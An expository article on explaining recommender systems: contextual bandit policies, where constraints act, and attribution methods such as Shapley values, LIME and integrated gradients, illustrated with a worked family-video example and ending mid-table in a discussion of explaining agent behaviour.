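# Explaining a Recommender's Choices: Which Context Features Drive Predicted Reward and Fit to Constraints

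## How a recommender turns a context into a choice

A recommender system is software that selects the few items each person sees from a large collection, such as the next video, the lead article on a front page or the advertisement beside it. Most recommenders learn from behaviour by logging what they showed and what people did next, then fitting a model that predicts how people will respond to each item. The prediction depends on the item and on the context, which is all the information the system reads before it chooses, such as the active profile, the device, the time of day and the viewing history. Each piece of this information is a context feature.

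Explaining a recommendation means identifying which context features it depended on, and how. This is difficult for a large recommender because it chooses in stages. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual arrangement. One stage retrieves candidates, further models score them one by one with increasing accuracy, and a last stage assembles the page using a small model and hand-written rules for quotas, de-duplication, and commercial boosting. A feature can strongly affect a score without affecting the page, or the reverse. Separating these effects requires a description of the recommender that is simpler than a production system but still exact.

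### The contextual bandit loop

A recommender can be described as a contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several arms, does not know what each one pays, and can find out only by pulling them. In *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (Wang, 2021), an arm is an item, pulling it means recommending it, and the reward is the user's feedback. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees useful information before each pull.

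Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, wrote the loop down for the news panel on Yahoo's front page. Each visit is one round:

1. The algorithm observes the user and the articles available at that moment, with their features.
2. It picks one article on the strength of past rewards and receives a reward, 1 for a click and 0 for none.
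3. It updates its selection rule with the new record of context, article and reward.

The second step does not show what the visitor would have done with a different article, and the system cannot find out later because the same visit does not happen twice. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this partial feedback "bandit feedback" and contrasts it with the position of an investor, who can buy one stock in the morning and still see the closing prices of all the others.

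Inside the loop, a reward model predicts the reward of each item in the given context, and a policy turns those predictions into a choice or into a probability for each item. The simplest policy picks the item with the highest predicted reward. Many bandit systems use a linear reward model, in which each item has a base value and one weight per context feature. The predicted reward is the base value plus the weights of the features that are present. Each weight is its feature's contribution to the prediction, as Wang notes, which makes the linear model a natural place to begin with explanations.

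Real systems are harder to interpret. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that has chosen the mix of music and podcasts on Spotify's Home page since March 2025. Its reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers, so no single weight gives the effect of time of day. Even a linear model can be hard to interpret if its inputs are. Li and colleagues compressed 1,193 entries per user into six numbers: degrees of membership in five clusters of users, and a constant. The weight on membership in a cluster is exact, but the cluster doesn't correspond to anything a visitor or an editor would recognise.

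### Why a system explores

A policy that always shows the item with the highest predicted reward can get stuck on an inferior item. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three items whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The system starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst item first and succeeds twice. The estimate for that item rises above 0.5, so the system shows it again, and the estimate settles near 0.7. The estimates for the other two stay at 0.5 because the system never shows them. It therefore keeps showing the worst item indefinitely and never collects the data that would show the others are better.

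The remedy is exploration, in which the system sometimes shows an item other than the predicted best to learn about it. The crudest version, ε-greedy, picks at random in a small fraction ε of rounds. Spotify's bandit does this 1.5% of the time. Feijer and colleagues found that random picks centred on the user's past mix of content worked better than uniform ones, which often produced pages far from what the user wanted.

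LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, directs exploration at what the system does not yet know. It keeps a linear reward model for each item and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

LinUCB gives each item the score θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x) and shows the item with the highest score. Here x is the list of context features, θ is the item's estimated weights, and α is a number the operator sets. The matrix A records the contexts in which the system has shown the item. It starts as the identity matrix, and the system adds xxᵀ to it at every showing. If the context has four entries, all equal to 1, the square root is √4 = 2 for an item with no showings. After 100 showings in that same context it falls to √(4/401), about 0.10, so the score comes mostly from the predicted reward, θᵀx. On a week of randomised Yahoo traffic from May 2009, LinUCB achieved a click rate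 12.5% above that of an ε-greedy rule that ignored context. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights across articles beat the ε-greedy rule by 20.1%.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and was first meant for clinical trials, explores by choosing at random among plausible reward models. The system keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights of its reward model. In each round it draws one set of weights, shows the item that would be best if those weights were true, observes the reward and updates the distribution. For linear rewards, it draws the weights from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with a spread set by a matrix built from past contexts, as in LinUCB. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives the procedure in a few lines. The policy shows each item with the probability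 that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with two items that the system has tried a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third that it has tried five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third items have both succeeded 40% of the time, but the second has been tried often enough to show that it is worse than the first, so the policy rightly drops it. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved the first guarantee for the contextual version. They showed that the total reward lost by not knowing the best choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

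How much exploration helps depends on the setting. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li compared policies on real advertising contexts with simulated clicks. At their best settings, Thompson sampling lost 3.72% against the ideal policy and LinUCB lost 4.14%. A purely greedy policy, which never explores on purpose, lost 5.00%, and random choice lost 31.95%. The greedy policy did better than the three-item example might suggest, possibly because the changing contexts made its choices vary anyway.

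An explanation based only on predicted reward can be wrong when the recommender explores. Under LinUCB, the context features affect both the predicted reward and the uncertainty in an item's score, so an item can be chosen because the system has rarely shown it to similar people. Under Thompson sampling or ε-greedy, identical contexts can produce different items, and no context feature accounts for the difference.

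### Where a constraint can act

A recommender's choices must also follow rules. For example, a video needs a licence in the viewer's region, an ad can't be shown once the advertiser's budget runs out, and a parent may have set a limit. The recommender can apply such a rule before scoring, within the score, or after scoring.

A constraint applied before the policy chooses removes items from the set the policy considers. In the advertising data of Chapelle and Li, rules set by advertisers and publishers left between 1 and 5,910 of the 66,373 advertisements eligible, with a median of 514. When only one advertisement is eligible, the reward model has no effect on the choice. Context features often determine which items are eligible. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb picks a cover photo for each listing. Photos must first pass checks on quality and on whether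 they represent the property. A guest's search filter, such as "pool", then affects both which photos are eligible and how much engagement the model predicts for them.

A rule inside the score lowers the score of options that break it. Feijer and colleagues rank pages by (1 − λ) times relevance minus λ times the distance between the page's mix of content and a target mix. No page is excluded, and a relevant enough page wins despite a poor mix. According to *OneTrans-GSR*, ByteDance's system builds soft business preferences into the reward that trains the policy, and also adjusts item scores while serving. The adjustments can be inspected, but the preferences trained into the policy don't appear as a separate term.

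The third arrangement ranks the items first and then applies the rules to the ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) studies a filter of this type, which removes activities with high predicted engagement but poor expected welfare for the user. The remaining items keep their order, but the top recommendation changes if the filter removes the highest-ranked item.

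Some newer systems check constraints while they choose items, rather than in a separate step. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine in development at Uber Eats in which a single model generates the whole results page, one store or dish at a time, and checks the rules at every step. A page may include only one store per chain, so choosing a store rules out the others in its chain. In such a system, the fifth item may appear because the second ruled out an alternative.

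For a hard limit on single items, filtering before or after scoring leads to the same choice, provided the policy falls back on the next best item. But a system that filters first may never compute the barred item's score, in which case nobody can tell whether the limit changed the choice. Slivkins warns of a related fault in practice, where business logic overrides the policy's pick but the log records the final item as the policy's pick. This corrupts both the explanation and off-policy evaluation, which uses logged data to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

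### The family video example

A small invented service illustrates this with numbers. It has three items, Cartoon, Thriller and News, and uses three context features, each 0 or 1: whether it is evening, whether a child profile is active, and whether someone on the account recently watched a thriller. The features are present in 50%, 20% and 30% of visits, respectively, and are independent of one another. Real features seldom are, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. The predicted reward, which can be read as the chance that someone watches to the end, is a base plus the weights of the features that are present. A constraint score predicts how unsuitable the item is for whoever is watching, and the service may not show an item whose score exceeds 0.30.

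| Item | Base reward | Evening | Child profile | Recent thriller | Constraint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Thriller | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.45 | 0.05, plus 0.60 for a child profile |
| News | 0.15 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10, plus 0.05 for a child profile |

The policy scores every item, drops those over the limit, and shows the highest-scoring item that remains, without exploring.

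Partial feedback affects even this toy example. The service never shows News because it does not have the highest predicted reward in any of the eight possible contexts. If News's base of 0.15 is too low, the service will collect no data to correct it. Thriller exceeds the limit whenever a child profile is active, so logs gathered under the limit cannot contain a reward for Thriller with a child profile. The weight of −0.10 must therefore come from older data or an assumption. An explanation that cites this weight would correctly describe what the model uses but provide little evidence about what children do.

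Suppose all three features equal 1 on a visit because it is evening, a child profile is active, and someone recently watched a thriller.

| Item | Predicted reward | Constraint score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.02 | Shown |
| Thriller | 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.65 | Over the limit |
| News | 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.30 | 0.15 | Allowed, but scores lower |

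Thriller has the highest predicted reward, but the limit rules it out, so the service shows Cartoon, which has the second highest. The evening added 0.20 to the predicted reward of all three items, so it did not affect their ranking. The child profile added 0.25 to Cartoon's predicted reward and also pushed Thriller over the limit. The recent thriller slightly lowered Cartoon's predicted reward and greatly raised Thriller's.

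## Dividing a predicted reward among context features

On the visit just described, the reward model predicts 0.60 for Cartoon. An attribution assigns each context feature a share of that prediction. The division needs a baseline, because a feature can raise or lower a prediction only relative to some other prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as each input's contribution to a prediction relative to a baseline input.

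The shares explain the predicted reward of a single item, not why the policy picked that item. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses separate calculations to explain predictions and behaviour.

### From weights to Shapley values

The weights in Cartoon's linear reward model almost explain its predictions on their own, but they assign credit only to features that are present. On a daytime visit, the evening feature equals 0 and contributes nothing, even though the time of day is one reason the prediction is lower than usual.

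Measuring each feature from its mean solves this. Cartoon's mean predicted reward over all visits is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.335. Each feature's share is then its weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mean prediction | 0.335 |
| Evening | 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) | +0.10 |
| Child profile | 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) | +0.20 |
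| Recent thriller | −0.05 × (1 − 0.3) | −0.035 |
| Predicted reward | Sum | 0.60 |

The child profile gets twice as large a share as the evening, although its weight is only a quarter larger, because child profiles are rarer than evenings. On a daytime visit, the time of day would get a share of −0.10.

Most reward models aren't linear, and in those the effect of a feature depends on the values of the others. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. The features are the players. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is

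φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known in addition to S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula is therefore equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording the change in the prediction when i is revealed, and averaging that change over every order.

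Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Passing a vote requires a majority, which takes at least two parties, and any two are enough. The second party to join therefore always completes the majority. Each party is second in a third of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though one holds only 2 seats.

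Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal shares.
- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

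For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the calculation in the table. Revealing feature i replaces its mean μᵢ with its value xᵢ, so the expected output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. This change doesn't depend on which features are already known, so its average over all orderings is also wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Lundberg and Lee state this result but give the model's intercept as the starting value, which must instead be the mean prediction. Adding the three shares to Cartoon's base of 0.20 would give only 0.465.

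The exact calculation requires v(S) for every subset of features, which means 8 subsets for three features and more than a billion for thirty. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoid repeating this work by training a model to predict the shares directly, which spreads the computation over many explanations.

### LIME and integrated gradients

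LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single input. It needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Break the input into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the features of a visit.
2. Create variants of the input by switching off random parts.
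3. Run the model on each variant and record its prediction.
4. Weight each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst sets, so that close variants count for more.
5. Select up to K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, then fit the weights of those parts by least squares and report them.

For Cartoon, with all three features allowed in the fit, LIME returns 0.20, 0.25 and −0.05. The width does not affect these values because the model is exactly linear. If a model is strongly nonlinear near the input, there may be no faithful linear fit, but the analyst can measure how well the fit matches the model on the variants and report this with the explanation.

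Each variant requires one model run. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop for 5,000 variants with a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Computers are faster now, but a busy recommender still can't run its model thousands of extra times for every item it shows.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings can produce shares that don't add up to the prediction. Their alternative, Kernel SHAP, keeps the regression but changes the weights in step 4 so that the shares are Shapley values. A variant that keeps s of n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. With ten features, a variant that keeps only one counts 70 times as much as a variant that keeps five. When there are many features, Kernel SHAP samples subsets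 instead of using all of them.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works from inside the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes, and a neural network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in one backward pass. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although this input accounts for the whole rise. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline:

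1. Choose a baseline input x′.
2. Place m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to the actual input x.
3. Compute the gradient of the output F at each point.
4. For each feature, average the gradients and multiply by the difference between its actual and baseline values.

As m grows, the result approaches

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The shares should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if they don't, the analyst needs more points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5%, while a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number of passes does not depend directly on the number of features, so the method suits long contexts. It requires a model with usable gradients, so it does not work on tree ensembles. With yes-or-no features, the line also runs through contexts that cannot occur, such as a visit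 that is four-tenths evening, and no training data constrain the network's output there.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only integrated gradients satisfies their axioms. Later papers gave counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provided four corrected sets of axioms. Even a sound uniqueness proof does not determine which baseline to use, and the choice of baseline often affects the shares more than the choice of method does.

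### The choice of baseline

The same prediction of 0.60 for Cartoon divides in different ways depending on the visit it is compared with.

| Baseline | Its prediction | Evening | Child profile | Recent thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime, adult profile, no recent thriller | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Average over all visits | 0.335 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.035 |
| Evening, adult profile, no recent thriller | 0.40 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
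| Evening, child profile, no recent thriller | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. An operator who wants to know why Cartoon scores above its usual level needs the average, while a parent who wants to know what switching to the child's profile did needs the third row. In the last row, the only feature left to explain the prediction is the recent thriller, which lowered it.

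For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. Context features rarely have an equivalent. A zero for "evening" means daytime, which is also information about the visit, and Cartoon's prediction at the all-zero baseline is 0.20. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider being able to choose the baseline useful. In their example of a refused loan, a baseline with the same age as the applicant gives age no share, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

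Using the average visit as the baseline is also a choice, and it needs care outside linear models. The average visit in the example is half evening and one-fifth child profile, which no real visit can be. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that it is sounder to compute shares against many real baselines and then average the shares. For a linear model, this gives the same result as using one average baseline, but for a neural network it generally doesn't. The operator still has to decide which visits to use as baselines. All of last year's visits, last week's evenings and this household's own history would give three different explanations.

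In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works, conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and propose that studies report them with the results. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of that disagreement arises because the methods make different comparisons, so a feature's share is nearly meaningless if it is published without its baseline.

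### What stands in for an unknown feature

A reward model needs a complete context, so computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. These can be fixed values from a single baseline or values drawn from data under one of two rules. The marginal rule, which some papers call interventional, draws the unknown features from all visits, regardless of the known features. The conditional, or observational, rule draws them only from visits that match the known features. These two rules give the same v(S) when features are independent, as in the family video example so far.

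The marginal and conditional rules can divide credit differently when a fourth feature records whether the visit comes from the children's tablet. Suppose the household uses the tablet exactly when a child profile is active, and Cartoon's reward model gives the tablet a weight of zero. Under the marginal rule, the child profile keeps its +0.20 and the tablet gets 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises by 0.20 when the first becomes known and does not rise again for the second. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets +0.10, even though the model does not use the tablet feature.

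Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional rule is wrong, using a minimal version of this case in which the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two inputs are always equal. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, and that the way to find the effect of a cause is to set it by hand while everything else varies as usual. Seeing that the tablet is in use changes what one should expect about the profile, but setting the tablet input to 1 does not, so setting inputs by hand leads to the marginal rule. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as a convenient approximation. On this view, SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule.

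Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models and found that the conditional shares differed more than the marginal shares from each feature's weight times (value minus mean). This result supports the marginal rule less than it appears to, because for a linear model that product is the marginal share. The experiment therefore measures how far apart the two rules are, and the case for the marginal rule has to rest on the causal argument.

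Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. The nullity axiom gives no credit to a feature that adds nothing to v, but under the conditional rule a feature can change v without appearing in the model. In a Lasso model they fitted to diabetes data, seven of the ten features had zero weight, and the conditional rule still gave those seven credit. The rule also gives all features equal shares, regardless of the model, when every feature value in a context is unique in the data, as exact times and durations tend to be. This happens because any one of those values is enough to identify the visit.

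The marginal rule is also flawed, because it feeds the model impossible contexts, such as the children's tablet with an adult profile. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, the model's output for these contexts has little practical relevance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both rules, since the conditional rule avoids impossible contexts only by requiring a second model of how the features relate. This second model is hard to build because it must cover every subset of features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates these relations with large pre-trained models for tabular data.

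Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let simulated applicants reset up to ten of their top-ranked features to the average. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than using the conditional one, as one would expect, because the conditional rule can credit features the model doesn't use, and resetting those doesn't change the prediction. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to the dropped ones. The marginal rule also spread credit when they trained a different model that keeps correlated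 genes together.

The two camps agree that the conditional rule can credit a feature the model does not use, but they disagree about how people will interpret that credit when checking a model for fairness. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model and found that the rule still gave it credit because it correlates with waist size and other features. They see this as a way to detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature by proxy. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model takes the feature as an input.

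The marginal rule is the better default for an operator who wants to know which context features a reward model relies on, because it gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional rule is better for finding out whether predictions track something that isn't an input to the model, such as age. Researchers have not settled on one rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which develops confidence intervals for it, describes the choice as unsettled.

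### Interactions and scores that cancel

One number per feature cannot show how features work together. Suppose a different reward model predicts the following for Cartoon, with no recent thriller:

| | Adult profile | Child profile |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Evening | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Evening raises the predicted reward by 0.10 for adults and lowers it by 0.10 for children, perhaps because it is close to their bedtime. For an evening visit with a child profile, compared with a daytime visit with an adult profile, the Shapley value of evening is the average of +0.10 and −0.10, which is zero. The Shapley value of the child profile is +0.20. Time of day still changes the prediction by 0.10 for either profile, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from the zero that it doesn't matter.

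Methods that satisfy similar axioms can also divide an interaction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, since only that input limits the result. The Shapley value assigns one half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective, and acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions.

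Correlated features can produce large scores that cancel. In the tablet example, suppose retraining changes the Cartoon weights to +1.25 for the child profile and −1.00 for the tablet. The two features always occur together, so their combined effect is still +0.25 and the predictions for real visits stay the same. The marginal shares, however, become +1.00 and −0.80. A reader would infer that the tablet strongly discourages people from watching cartoons, but no visit could show this effect because the tablet never appears without the child profile. Under the conditional rule, each feature still gets +0.10. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises marginal and single-baseline attributions in general for overemphasising a model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure.

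Feature rankings can still be unstable under the conditional rule. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and extends the proof to conditional attributions when two features have equal effects. Its experiment used sets of 20 tree models trained on data with a correlation of 0.9. When the true effects differed by only 0.10, the order of the two features remained highly unstable in both versions of SHAP tested, and a larger difference stabilised both together. The experiment used the interventional mode of a software package, so it is poor evidence about true conditional attributions.

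A practical remedy is to treat features that always occur together as one feature. The child profile and the tablet then get a single joint score of +0.20 under either rule and with either set of weights. The operator can no longer score them separately, but the data were never enough to distinguish their effects.

### When the context is a long viewing history

Many recommenders take as input a list of everything a person has watched, bought or saved. Each item in the catalogue becomes a feature, equal to 1 if it is in the person's history and 0 if not. There may be thousands of features, nearly all of them zero, which makes exact Shapley values infeasible to compute. If integrated gradients uses the obvious baseline, a new user with an empty history, any item missing from the person's real history gets no share, because its feature stays at zero along the whole line from the baseline to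 that history. Yet the fact that someone has never watched a popular film can be as informative to a recommender as the films they did watch.

SPINRec, the method that Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, developed, replaces the empty history with the histories of other people:

1. Draw a number of real user histories at random to serve as baselines.
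2. For each one, run integrated gradients from that history to the history of the person in question, which yields a complete set of shares.
3. Test each set by removing or restoring the items it ranks highest and measuring how the recommendation changes.
4. Keep the set that does best on the test.

If the other person watched an item and this person did not, the item's value now changes from 1 to 0 along the line, so its absence can receive a share. Testing accounts for most of the computation, which grows in proportion to the number of baselines, the model size and the catalogue size. Barkan and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about ten baselines.

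The tests of SPINRec used film ratings from MovieLens, music ratings from Yahoo and saved images from Pinterest, with three kinds of recommender. Matrix factorisation represents users and items as short lists of numbers and multiplies them. A variational autoencoder compresses a person's history and reconstructs it. Neural collaborative filtering adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. One measure removes items from a person's history step by step, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how often the recommended item stays in the top five. A lower figure means the explanation found items the recommender relied on.

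| Data and recommender | SPINRec | Plain path integration | FIA | LIME variant | SHAP variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0.644 | 0.812 |
| MovieLens, autoencoder | 0.189 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.502 | 0.602 |
| MovieLens, neural filtering | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.291 | 0.501 |
| Yahoo, matrix factorisation | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.360 | 0.530 |
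| Yahoo, autoencoder | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.576 | 0.605 |
| Yahoo, neural filtering | 0.238 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.290 | 0.561 |

Plain path integration is integrated gradients without SPINRec's sampled histories, and FIA uses influence functions to estimate the effect of each history item. SPINRec has the lowest figure in every row, but plain path integration already achieves most of the improvement over LIME and SHAP. Sampling adds little for matrix factorisation and more for the autoencoder, which is consistent with the idea that more expressive models make greater use of absent items. The SHAP variant simplifies the problem by clustering, so its poor results may not apply to exact Shapley values.

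The comparison also favours SPINRec by letting it choose among several explanations. SPINRec keeps the one that scores best on a removal or restoration test and is then evaluated on tests of the same family, while plain path integration produces only one explanation. A version that averaged the sampled explanations instead of selecting one would show how much of the gain comes from realistic baselines and how much from selection, but the published comparison does not include one. Selection also means that two people's explanations may start from different baselines, so their scores are not directly comparable.

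When a service tells people "because you watched these", the recommendation often doesn't depend on the few items it names. After Barkan and colleagues removed the four history items that SPINRec ranked highest, the recommended film stayed in the top five for 64% to 91% of MovieLens users, depending on the recommender. The range was 46% to 50% for Yahoo's music data. A long history contains many items that support the same recommendation, so removing any few often leaves it in place.

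### The model and the viewer

An attribution can be exact and still be uninformative about people. Janzing and colleagues state that their causal claims concern the algorithm's output, not the world outside the computer. In the Cartoon attribution, the evening's +0.10 is the amount it adds to the reward model's prediction relative to an average visit. This does not show whether evenings make anyone keener on cartoons. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions support such causal claims only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

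The gap between what drives the model's prediction and what drives the viewer's behavior is wider than usual in a recommender, because the system's earlier choices shaped its training data. Suppose an earlier policy showed Cartoon in the evening mainly to households that had finished a cartoon that week, and the current model doesn't have that fact as an input. These households would have watched Cartoon at any hour, but the model attributes their viewing to the evening and gives that feature too much weight. Every attribution method in this section would accurately report the inflated weight.

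The shares also don't show how much data supports them. The prediction of 0.30 for News on the same visit divides as exactly as Cartoon's, into a baseline of 0.24, +0.10 for the evening, −0.04 for the child profile and 0 for the recent thriller. But the service never shows News, so it collects no data to test those numbers.

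## Why the features behind the prediction may not be those behind the choice

The evening raised Cartoon's predicted reward by 0.10 over an average visit, but it raised the other two items' predicted rewards by the same amount and did not affect the suitability limit, so the service would also have shown Cartoon in the daytime. An operator who asks why the service showed Cartoon and receives each feature's share of its predicted reward will wrongly conclude that the evening contributed to the choice.

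The same confusion has arisen in reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. Several papers had tried to explain such agents by applying SHAP to their estimates of future reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that the resulting shares explain only the estimate. They called their alternative SVERL, after the paper's title. A contextual bandit is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, with one decision per visit and an immediate reward, so SVERL carries over to a recommender with few changes.

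### Predictions, behaviour and outcomes

In the full version of SVERL, Beechey and colleagues separate three things to explain. A prediction is an estimate of the reward, behaviour is how the agent acts, and an outcome is the reward that its action really earns. All three use the Shapley formula but need different definitions of v(S), the value when only the features in the set S are known. Let x be the context of the visit, X the context of a random visit and a an item. For a recommender, the definitions become:

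- Prediction: v(S) = E[ r̂(X, a) | X_S = x_S ], the average predicted reward of item a over all visits that match the known features.
- Behaviour: v(S) = E[ π(a | X) | X_S = x_S ], the average probability that the policy shows item a over the same visits.
- Outcome: v(S) = Σₐ π_S(a) × r(x, a), where π_S(a) is the behaviour value for item a, and r(x, a) is the average reward that the item really earns in this context.

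In the outcome formula, missing information changes what the policy shows but not the facts of the visit, such as whether a child is watching.

The 2023 paper gives an example that closely parallels the evening feature. An agent starts in the bottom row of a small grid, and the goal lies beyond the top row. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The average of these values is 8.5, so when the value is attributed in a bottom square, the row's share is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5. But north is the best move from every square, so the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it observes its row.

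A feature can also affect the choice but get no share of the prediction. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the best possible result is a draw, so an agent that plays perfectly predicts a return of zero from every position, and all nine squares get a prediction share of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row and threatens a third, the outcome attribution gives those two squares the largest shares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

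### What the agent would do without a feature

A behaviour attribution depends on what the agent would do if it lacked some of its information, which its ordinary behaviour may never reveal. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The vehicle turns right, then left, and arrives. Either turn at the first junction leads to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

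Suppose vehicle A follows the arrow on a sign and turns at random if the arrow isn't visible. Vehicle B can use either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only if neither is visible. The two drive identically when the whole sign is visible, but their attributions differ.

| Quantity explained | A: arrow | A: distance | B: arrow | B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right at the first junction | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
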